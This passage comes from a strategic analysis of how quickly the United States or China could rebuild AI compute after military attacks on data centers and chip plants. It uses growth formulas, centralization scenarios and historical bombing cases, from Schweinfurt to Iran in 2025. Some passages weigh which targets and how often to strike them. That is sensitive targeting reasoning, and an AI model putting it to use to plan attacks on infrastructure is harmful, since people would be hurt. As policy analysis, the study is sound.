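A developer could also keep its big campuses in peacetime and prepare to train across whichever sites survived an attack. At 5 gigabits a second, the top speed in Google's four-region run, the 2-terabyte update from the trillion-parameter model would take about 53 minutes to send. A cluster that finished a training step every five seconds would complete about 640 steps in that time, compared with the 500 between exchanges in the original DiLoCo work. Compressing the update to four bits per parameter would cut the transfer time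 to 13 minutes, or 160 steps. The surviving sites could therefore train together over fairly ordinary links if the method works for a model 80 times as large as Google's and the engineers have rehearsed the switch to distributed training.

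## How quickly a state could rebuild after losing its compute

A state that lost 90% of its AI chips in one attack could replace them in about seven months if chip plants kept delivering and somebody kept paying for new data centers. If chip production stopped too, the state would fall behind by roughly the length of the stoppage, which could be years. In either case, the government could protect its most advanced AI work by taking surviving chips from other users.

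### What the defender would still have

Model weights and code survive wherever their owner has stored copies, and most researchers work in offices far from the chips. OpenAI's headquarters is in San Francisco, for example, while its Stargate campus is in Texas.

A developer that somehow lost every copy of its weights could start again from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though that comparison covers only cyber tasks. An American developer might hesitate to build on a Chinese model because it could contain hidden behavior, but a Chinese developer would have less reason to worry.

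Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent chips. A state left with 10,000 such chips could therefore run more than 1,000 copies, which could write code and help with research while the state rebuilt.

The defender would also have chips that the attack missed. American companies have data centers in other countries, Chinese developers rent chips abroad, and many more are always on their way to a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were working, depending on whether installation took six months or three. Even an attack on every working AI chip in the world would have missed between a fifth and two-fifths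 of those sold.

### How fast companies have built clusters

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, the first large cluster of xAI (now SpaceXAI). According to the company's own account, *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders told xAI that the project would take 24 months. It finished the first stage in 122 days and took another 92 to double the cluster to 200,000 chips. The same account gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full size, about two months more than the sum of those two better-known figures.

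xAI installed the chips quickly. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. xAI spent most of the 122 days preparing the building and its power supply, even though it started with a vacant Electrolux factory. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* adds that the company often arranged power faster than the grid could supply it.

A state recovering from an attack could convert empty factories in the same way, but it would have to find enough electricity for them. 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, and at that rate a cluster the size of Colossus 1 needs about 260 megawatts. Its builders would also compete with crews at every other damaged site for electricians, cooling equipment and transformers, and a new power transformer normally takes more than two years to arrive.

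Larger campuses take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* found that the sites it tracked needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The one-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The work goes much faster if a hall already has power and cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to get newly delivered hardware working in May 2025, but weeks by the end of that year.

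With the industry growing this fast, the defender would already be building data centers for next year's chips. If the attacker hit only working sites, the unfinished ones would stay on schedule and would soon hold more compute than the attack had destroyed.

### How growth replaces lost chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth has slowed. A November 2026 entry in its *AI chips* puts the latest year's increase at 2.6-fold. The amount of compute that chipmakers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

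The effect of one attack follows from the growth rate. Suppose a state's stock of compute grows by a factor g each year, an attack destroys a fraction f of it, and new chips keep arriving exactly as planned. Count the stock before the attack as 1. After t years the state would have had gᵗ, but it has gᵗ − f, because the only chips missing are the ones the attacker destroyed. Without the attack, it would have reached that smaller amount earlier, by

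L(t) = −ln(1 − f·g⁻ᵗ) / ln g years.

This is the state's lag. The table shows the lag after an attack that destroys 90 percent of the stock.

| | Growth of 2.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on the day of the attack | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Lag one year later | 5.3 months | 3.9 months | 3.2 months |
| Lag two years later | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
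| Time needed to regain the old stock | 8.1 months | 7.0 months | 6.5 months |

If a state's stock of chips triples every year, an attack that destroys 90% of them leaves it with as many as it had 2.1 years earlier. It regains its old stock in only seven months, because chip plants now produce far more than they did then. It reaches any larger stock at most seven months later than it would have without the attack. Even if the attack destroyed every chip, that delay would be at most 7.6 months, the time the stock takes to double.

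Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI campus, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If Google gave up its deliveries, about ten weeks of Broadcom's output could replace that campus's chips.

Newer chips would also be better suited to some work than the ones they replaced. Running AI agents, for example, depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, and capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in the year when ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a state that had lost 90 percent of this capacity would be less than two months behind after a year.

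These results depend heavily on chip deliveries continuing as planned. With threefold growth, if investors pulled back and the state received only half of the planned chips in the first year, it would end that year 11 months behind instead of 3.9. It would still be 2.6 months behind a year later, even if deliveries returned to the planned level. The formula also assumes that the attacker does not strike again and that buildings and power are available for every new chip.

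China's chip deliveries would be less secure than America's. China depends partly on smuggling, and after attacking Chinese data centers, the United States would presumably try harder to stop it. The United States could also press other countries to stop renting chips to Chinese developers.

### When chip production stops too

If deliveries stop for T years and then pick up where they left off, all later growth happens T years late. Once deliveries resume, the total lag is T + L(t − T), where L is the lag from losing installed chips alone. Replacing a destroyed fab would take at least about two years. If deliveries stopped for that long, annual growth was threefold, and the attack destroyed 90 percent of installed chips, the state would be two years and four months behind one year after deliveries resumed. It would still be two years behind if the attacker had spared the installed chips.

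If undamaged plants kept delivering a tenth of the planned chips during those two years, the lag would be about two years instead of two years and four months. The industry had planned to deliver eight times the number of chips installed before the attack, so a tenth of those deliveries would equal 80 percent of the installed chips, almost replacing the 90 percent that the attack destroyed.

The level at which production resumes matters even more. If companies have to rebuild their plants, it is reasonable to assume that production restarts at its old level. But a blockade might leave the plants intact and idle for a year while equipment makers and builders elsewhere kept expanding the industry. Output could then return directly to the level it would have reached without the blockade, and the state would lose only the missing year's chips. If an attack had also destroyed 90 percent of its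 stock of chips, the state would be about four months behind a year after deliveries resumed, compared with nearly 16 months if production had to restart at its old level.

### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A state's leading AI developer uses only part of the country's compute, so after an attack the government could replace the developer's losses with chips from other users. If the developer had a share s of national compute before the attack and receives 90 percent of what survives, it ends up with less than it had only if the attack destroys more than a fraction 1 − s/0.9 of the national total.

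| Leading developer's share before the attack | National loss it can absorb |
|---|---|
| 15% | 83% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 44% |

The real share was probably near the low end of that range at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the United States had 72 percent of the world's working AI chips, including all of OpenAI's, then OpenAI had 15 to 20 percent of American compute, depending on how many of the chips sold were working.

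A leading developer could gain even more research compute by cutting off its customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. A developer that did the same with 15 percent of national compute would use 7.5 percent for research. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's chips and the developer received nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 9 percent of the original total. Using all of that for research would give it a fifth more research compute than before the attack.

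It would also have almost no paying customers, so the government would have to fund it. Other companies would lose the chips that run their search engines, advertising and software, and other AI developers would suffer too. The five developers in Epoch AI's count used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of American compute if all those chips were in the United States. The government could not keep all five at full strength if the country lost more than about 40 percent of its compute.

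Competing developers have already transferred large amounts of compute by contract. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which shows that a developer can work with several kinds. A handful of cloud companies own most of the hardware, which would make it easier for a government to issue orders.

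The surviving chips would be less useful if they were scattered. An attacker would probably hit the largest campuses first, and pretraining across some 50 smaller sites might take about twice as much compute as pretraining at one site. The leading developer would then need twice as many chips as before to train a new model at the same speed. Scattering would affect experiments and trial-and-error training much less.

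The reserve of chips that a state could take from other users may also shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of world compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five, which would leave few other users to take from.

A government could also take these chips without being attacked. If it would have done so anyway as the race became more serious, its leading developer loses the full share of chips that the attack destroys. Centralization therefore protects a state only if it has not already given all its compute to its leading developer.

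### Whether better methods can make up for lost chips

Research finds that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Combined with a threefold yearly growth in chips, this increases effective compute about 8.5-fold a year. If methods kept improving at the same rate after an attack, the lags in the formula would be about half as long. Losing 90 percent of its chips would then put a state 13 months behind on the day of the attack and two months behind a year later.

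Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* addresses a different question but reaches an estimate of similar size. It equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. Losing 90 percent of its chips would cut a state's compute tenfold, which by the same formula would set it back 1.1 years if methods keep improving, or 2.1 years if they don't.

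Researchers might not be able to keep up that pace with a tenth of their chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that algorithmic advances do not depend on big clusters in particular places, so attacks could slow AI but not permanently stop it. It predicts that better methods, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier.

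That is a good argument against permanent denial, but it probably understates how much a sudden loss of chips would slow research. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A team that can run fewer experiments will take longer to learn which ideas work. The defender's rivals would also keep improving, so reaching today's frontier without large data centers might not be enough to catch them.

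Research is becoming more dependent on chips as AI does more of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That suggests AI is speeding up their work, although it measures their use of agents and not how much faster their methods improve. After an attack, researchers would have to divide their remaining chips between running agents and testing the agents' ideas.

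The delay to research also outlasts the loss of hardware. If a chip shortage halves the speed of research for seven months, the state loses three and a half months of improvement in its methods. At the growth rates above, this puts its effective compute about seven weeks behind, and new chips do not reduce that lag. The state could reduce it by copying methods that others publish or that its spies steal.

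### A model of attacks on compute

The 2026 model of attacks on AI compute combines these effects. It calculates the delay from an attack, meaning how much later a state would reach a given level of effective compute than it would have without the attack. That level corresponds either to an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers or to superintelligence.

The model takes its growth rate for world compute from *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This annual growth is the product of a roughly 1.35-fold gain from more efficient chips and a 1.65-fold gain from making more of them. The model starts China at about 14 percent of world compute and reduces this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States partly suppresses legal imports, smuggling and remote rental.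 It estimates each country's clusters from Epoch AI's data and uses the AI Futures Project's work on software progress, in which extra compute speeds up the discovery of better methods.

The attacks come in three sizes:

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers, or the chip and packaging plants, but not both | Very little delay from losing data centers; a peak delay nearly ten times as long from losing plants |
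| Medium | Data centers and plants in one campaign | A slightly longer peak delay, but the attack remains effective later in the race |
| Maximal | The same targets, then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

In the data center attacks, the attacker destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute. This has little effect because new deliveries soon outnumber the chips destroyed. Attacking the chip plants can remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years, but this works best early, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs.

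A medium attack remains useful later because a state that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. In the maximal attack, if destroyed plants cut deliveries by 90 percent and the attacker destroys 90 percent of the chips that still arrive, only one planned chip in a hundred goes into lasting use. The attacker would have to keep finding and reaching new sites for as long as the war lasts.

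The model's estimated delays range from roughly one to five years. In the model, attacks in the last year before superintelligence cause delays of at most three years. That is a long time in a close race, but it falls well short of preventing the rival from building superintelligence.

In the model's centralization scenario, the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of surviving compute and of all later additions. The developer also cuts the share it uses to serve customers from 37 percent to about 9 percent. Together, these changes nearly cancel the effect of a medium attack. After a minimal attack on the supply chain, the leading developer can end up ahead of its original schedule. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI but frighten Washington into giving one laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

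The estimates are sensitive to several assumptions. Compute has recently grown faster than the model's projection, which would make attacks on data centers even less effective. A state that lost 90 percent of its chips would be 7.6 months behind after a year at 2.25-fold growth, but 5.3 months behind at the recent 2.6-fold rate. However, the limit on late delays depends on AI greatly accelerating AI research. If that acceleration is weak, better methods will make up for less of the lost hardware and delays could be longer.

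The model also covers only attacks on compute, leaving out damage to the power grid and the deaths of researchers, either of which could lengthen the delay. And it assumes that the defender keeps paying for all the data centers it had planned, which is much less certain.

### Who would pay to rebuild

Amazon's slow recovery in the Gulf casts doubt on that assumption. At the end of April, almost two months after the first strikes, 37 of its services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Haranas reports that in September the company gave up on restoring some customers' data. A state that rebuilt at this pace would be far behind the formula's schedule.

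But Amazon as a whole kept growing, and it could build nearly all of its new data centers outside the range of Iranian drones. This fits the model, in which new sites make up for damaged ones that may never reopen. Recovering this way requires somewhere safe to build. The United States might have such places after a Chinese attack with a limited number of missiles, but China might not if American bombers could keep returning.

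Private investors would want assurance that an attack would not be repeated. By one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, and insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. At that price, full cover for a $30 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion. The American or Chinese government could insure the sites itself, but taking over the companies' whole construction budget would be much harder. The largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on compute in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP.

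War also slows construction, and delays caused by frightened builders and investors could set the defender back more than the attack itself. For the UAE, Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider scenarios in which a short war delays new data centers by six months and a long war delays them by a year, though they stress that good data are scarce. If every new data center in a country opened a year late, its compute would stay about a year behind, even if the attack had destroyed no chips. If deliveries stayed on schedule and compute tripled each year, a country that lost 90 percent of its chips would be only about four months behind a year later.

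## Whether past strikes on weapons and industrial programs bought time

No state is known to have attacked another's frontier AI effort to delay it, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on weapons factories, fuel plants and nuclear sites. Some of these attacks gained the attacker no measurable time, while others stopped the work permanently.

| Case | What the attack destroyed | What survived | How the target responded | Estimated delay |
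|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ball bearings, 1943–44 | Much of the capacity at Schweinfurt | Most machine tools, large stocks | Spread production out, redesigned equipment | No measurable effect on essential war production |
| German aircraft, 1944 | Most of the main factory buildings | Most machine tools | Moved to small and underground plants | Disputed; output still rose |
| German synthetic fuel, 1944–45 | About 95% of output | Small stocks, repair crews | A huge repair effort | Lasted until the surrender |
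| Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Scientists and money | A secret enrichment program | Disputed, from none to several years |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Little it could use without foreign help | Denied everything and cleared the site | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, 2025 | Three enrichment plants, wholly or in large part | Probably most of its enriched uranium | Shut out inspectors | A few months to two years |

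### German bearings and aircraft

American planners chose ball bearings as a target in 1943 because almost every engine and vehicle needed them, and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The first raid, in August, cut the town's September output to about a third of its earlier level. The Americans lost about 60 bombers in the second raid, in October, and did not attack the town again for four months.

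During the pause, a new German official with sweeping powers spread production over more sites, engineers redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and factories drew on their stocks. The bombs had also damaged the buildings more than the machine tools inside. Some factories ran so short that they sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to collect bearings by the case, but by autumn 1944 bearing output had returned to its pre-raid level.

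The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), commissioned by the American government, found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that prompt repeat attacks on all the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within four months. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that bearings may have been a good target and that the mistake may have been the four-month gap between attacks.

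Aircraft production recovered too. Heavy raids in early 1944 damaged or destroyed most of the buildings in Germany's main aircraft factories, and the industry moved into hundreds of smaller plants, some in tunnels and mines. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* treats this dispersal as one of the most important effects of the bombing. Germany still built almost 40,000 aircraft in 1944, up from under 16,000 in 1942, partly because it switched from bombers to smaller fighters.

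The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, thought Germany could absorb so much bombing because its economy had slack. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts his calculation that Hitler did not fully mobilize the economy until late in the war. Later historians have challenged this. Richard Overy argued that Germany had mobilized heavily from early on. Adam Tooze argued that British raids on the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, halted the growth of arms production for much of 1943.

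Tooze's argument applies to any fast-growing industry. Rising output does not prove that an attack failed, because output might have risen faster without it. A year after an attack, the United States might have more AI chips than before and still be several months behind where it would have been.

### German fuel

The attacks on synthetic fuel plants, which made oil from coal, worked much better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, monthly output fell from a peak of 316,000 tons to 107,000 in June 1944 and 17,000 by September. Aviation fuel output fell by 97 percent in five months. In March 1945, Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of fuel.

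German crews repaired these plants quickly, just as they had repaired the bearing factories. At one stage as many as 350,000 people were working on repairs. But Allied bombers kept returning. They hit Leuna, one of the largest plants, 22 times between May 1944 and April 1945, often soon after production had restarted. Ukraine used the same approach against Russian refineries.

Germany also had no other source of fuel. Its reserves were small, and in August 1944 it lost the Romanian oil fields that had supplied most of its imports. Its dispersed factories were building fighters in record numbers, but many of them could not fly for lack of fuel.

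### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed the reactor was part of a secret weapons program. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's stated aim, because it destroyed the reactor and any weapons work that depended on it.

The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote that the raid on Osiraq had halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever". Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, contrasted his claim with the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at all. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, safeguards were in place to stop Iraq from diverting any, and the attack may have made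 Saddam more determined.

Later events support much of Reiter's case. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the later US government investigation of Iraqi weapons, which found that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into a more secret uranium enrichment program by the mid-1980s. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program grew from 400 people to 7,000. Hamza was unreliable on other points, but inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a large enrichment effort that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed.

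Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed conclusion. The attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but after a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

How long the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have started a weapons program anyway, losing the reactor may have delayed it by several years; otherwise, the raid brought a bomb closer. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed, not the raid, ended the program.

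### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria said it had never had a reactor, removed the wreckage and put up another building in its place. It let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, visit once. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

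Syria had little to rebuild with. The reactor's design and much of the expertise were North Korean, and Syria had no nuclear industry that could replace them. After the attack, foreign intelligence agencies were also watching for another shipment. Iraq had lost a foreign-built reactor too, but it had oil money and enough scientists to try another route to a bomb.

Secrecy on both sides made it easier for Syria to give up the project. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to retaliate or to show that he could rebuild. Because he had never acknowledged the project, he could also abandon it without admitting defeat.

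Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site. After that, Syria could hardly have built a reactor there. The years from 2007 to 2011 are therefore the best evidence that the attack itself worked. Four years without a known attempt to rebuild is a good result for one night's bombing, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would have stopped a richer and more stable state for as long.

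### Iran since June 2025

Officials immediately disagreed about what the June 2025 attacks on Iran had achieved, at Fordow and elsewhere. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that "we brought to ruin Iran's nuclear program" (Fortune, 2025). MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agency initially put the setback at "a few months". A week later, a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that what the attacks achieved depends on how much of the underground plant survived and whether Iran can still reach its uranium.

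A later American estimate falls between these figures. Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters, reports that intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the attack and in about a year after it. By that measure, the attack added six to nine months to the time Iran would need.

That figure describes how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to, not the date when it will have one. Iran has made no verified move toward a bomb in the almost 18 months since the attack, but nobody outside its government knows whether it would have done so without the attack.

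The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. After two months of fighting, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The new attacks were aimed mostly at conventional military targets, and reports conflict about strikes on nuclear sites. Ynetnews reported in the spring that Israel had hit several significant nuclear facilities, while Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) carries a November report that there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025.

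The main reason the estimate is not longer is Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Just before the 2025 attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to 10 bombs if enriched further. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade (around 90 percent) was therefore already done. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a Washington research group's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at the Isfahan nuclear complex and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow. The material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

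Inspectors cannot check the bombed sites because Iran has kept the IAEA out of them since June 2025. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

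Stephen reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran says IAEA inspections must wait until the war has permanently ended. That may take some time. On December 1, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement to end the nine-month war, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). So there is no postwar assessment yet, and existing assessments rest on intelligence that nobody can confirm on the ground.

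### What made some delays last

Fuel was a better target than bearings because Germany could not store enough of it, design around it or buy it elsewhere. In AI, the closest equivalent to fuel is the plants that make and package advanced chips. Data centers are weaker targets because a developer can move its work from one to another.

But even losing its chip supply would not stop a state's AI effort the way losing fuel plants stopped the German air force. Germany used up most of its fuel reserves within about six months, whereas AI chips keep working for years. The state might, however, fall far behind a rival that was still growing.

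Germany's experience also suggests that an attacker has to return before repairs are finished, and how often depends on the target. The Allies had to bomb Leuna again every two weeks. A destroyed fab would take at least two years to replace, so an attacker might have to return only once or twice to keep it out of action. New data centers would be harder to suppress, since a state can convert an empty factory into one in a few months and choose a different town each time.

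The Allies could bomb Leuna repeatedly because their escort fighters had largely beaten the German air force by then, and Germany could not bomb the American factories building the planes. Neither the United States nor China could count on being able to bomb the other's territory repeatedly. Israel did not need to do so in Iraq or Syria, where each target was a single building.

The cases differ most clearly in the state's ability to rebuild. Syria depended on one foreign supplier and stopped. Iran can make its own centrifuges, so it could in principle restart without outside help. The United States and China have far more money and engineers than Syria or Iran, but neither country can make everything it needs for advanced chips. China cannot buy EUV machines, and the United States would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to replace lost chip production. An attack would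 gain more time by destroying something the state cannot replace alone than by destroying something it can make at home.

Small, valuable assets also often survive strikes. Iran could hide a few dozen cylinders of enriched uranium that held most of the value of its enrichment work, much as an AI developer can keep copies of its weights and code at distant sites. But the uranium is closer to a finished product, because weights are of little use without chips.

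Finally, a target's government may give up, as Syria's apparently did. This seems the least likely outcome in AI. Assad could abandon a reactor that few Syrians knew about. The American and Chinese AI industries are public, employ many people and serve many ordinary businesses, so a government that closed one down after an attack would be openly surrendering to a foreign power. It might agree to limits if its rival accepted the same ones, but the bombing would be only part of the reason for such a bargain.

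### Whether time bought by force is worth less

A common objection to preventive attacks is that they make the target more determined and more secretive, so a year gained by force is worth less than a year gained by agreement. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* makes this argument about nuclear programs, finding that a limited attack may halt a program for a while but may also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq in the 1980s is a good example of both.

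Limited evidence suggests that the strikes hardened Iran's determination. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported in September that Iran's case for building a bomb may be growing. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported in June that Western officials saw a greater risk of a secret bomb program than before the first strikes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts doubted further strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position.

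These are judgments about motives, which are hard to verify, and there are few cases to compare them with. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. States also tend to attack the programs that worry them most, so a target that continues afterward may have been unusually determined to begin with. Syria showed no sign of greater resolve after it was attacked. Germany was already fighting for survival, so bombing could hardly have made its government try harder.

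An attack could backfire if it made the target more determined and so sped up its work. Suppose a program has R years of work left at its old pace, an attack adds D years of work, and the target then works k times as fast. It finishes after (R + D)/k years, so the attack backfires if k is greater than 1 + D/R. If four years were left and the attack added one, a 25 percent increase in pace would cancel the delay. If only one year was left, the target would have to double its pace. A given increase in pace therefore offsets more of the delay from an early attack, because the target has longer to benefit from it.

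Iraq could speed up enormously because it had barely started. The leading American AI companies have much less room to speed up, since they already buy chips about as fast as the industry can make them. A frightened government could still speed up its leading developer by giving it most of the surviving chips, and this might cancel much of the delay.

Secrecy slows a program down, but it also makes the next attack harder to plan. It slowed Iraq, and it would slow an AI effort that had to split its chips among small hidden sites, avoid foreign suppliers and stop its researchers from discussing their work. A year after declaring Iran's nuclear facilities obliterated, Trump was threatening to bomb another suspected site, Pickaxe Mountain (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026).

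An attack can also make inspections less likely. Iran told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that a demand to inspect the bombed sites looked like an attempt to gather intelligence for another attack. A state whose data centers had been attacked would suspect the same of anyone who asked to count its remaining chips. AI data centers have no international inspections today, but an attack could make them much harder to start.

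Even so, a delay can be valuable. Iraq's secret program was still unfinished when the Gulf War ended it, and Syria's civil war began before Assad had made any known attempt to replace his reactor. Israel planned neither event, but both happened while the target still had no bomb. An attacker in an AI race would also gain on its rival during the delay. If its effective compute kept growing 8.5-fold a year, it would nearly triple in six months, provided that the attacker's chips and chip supply survived the retaliation.
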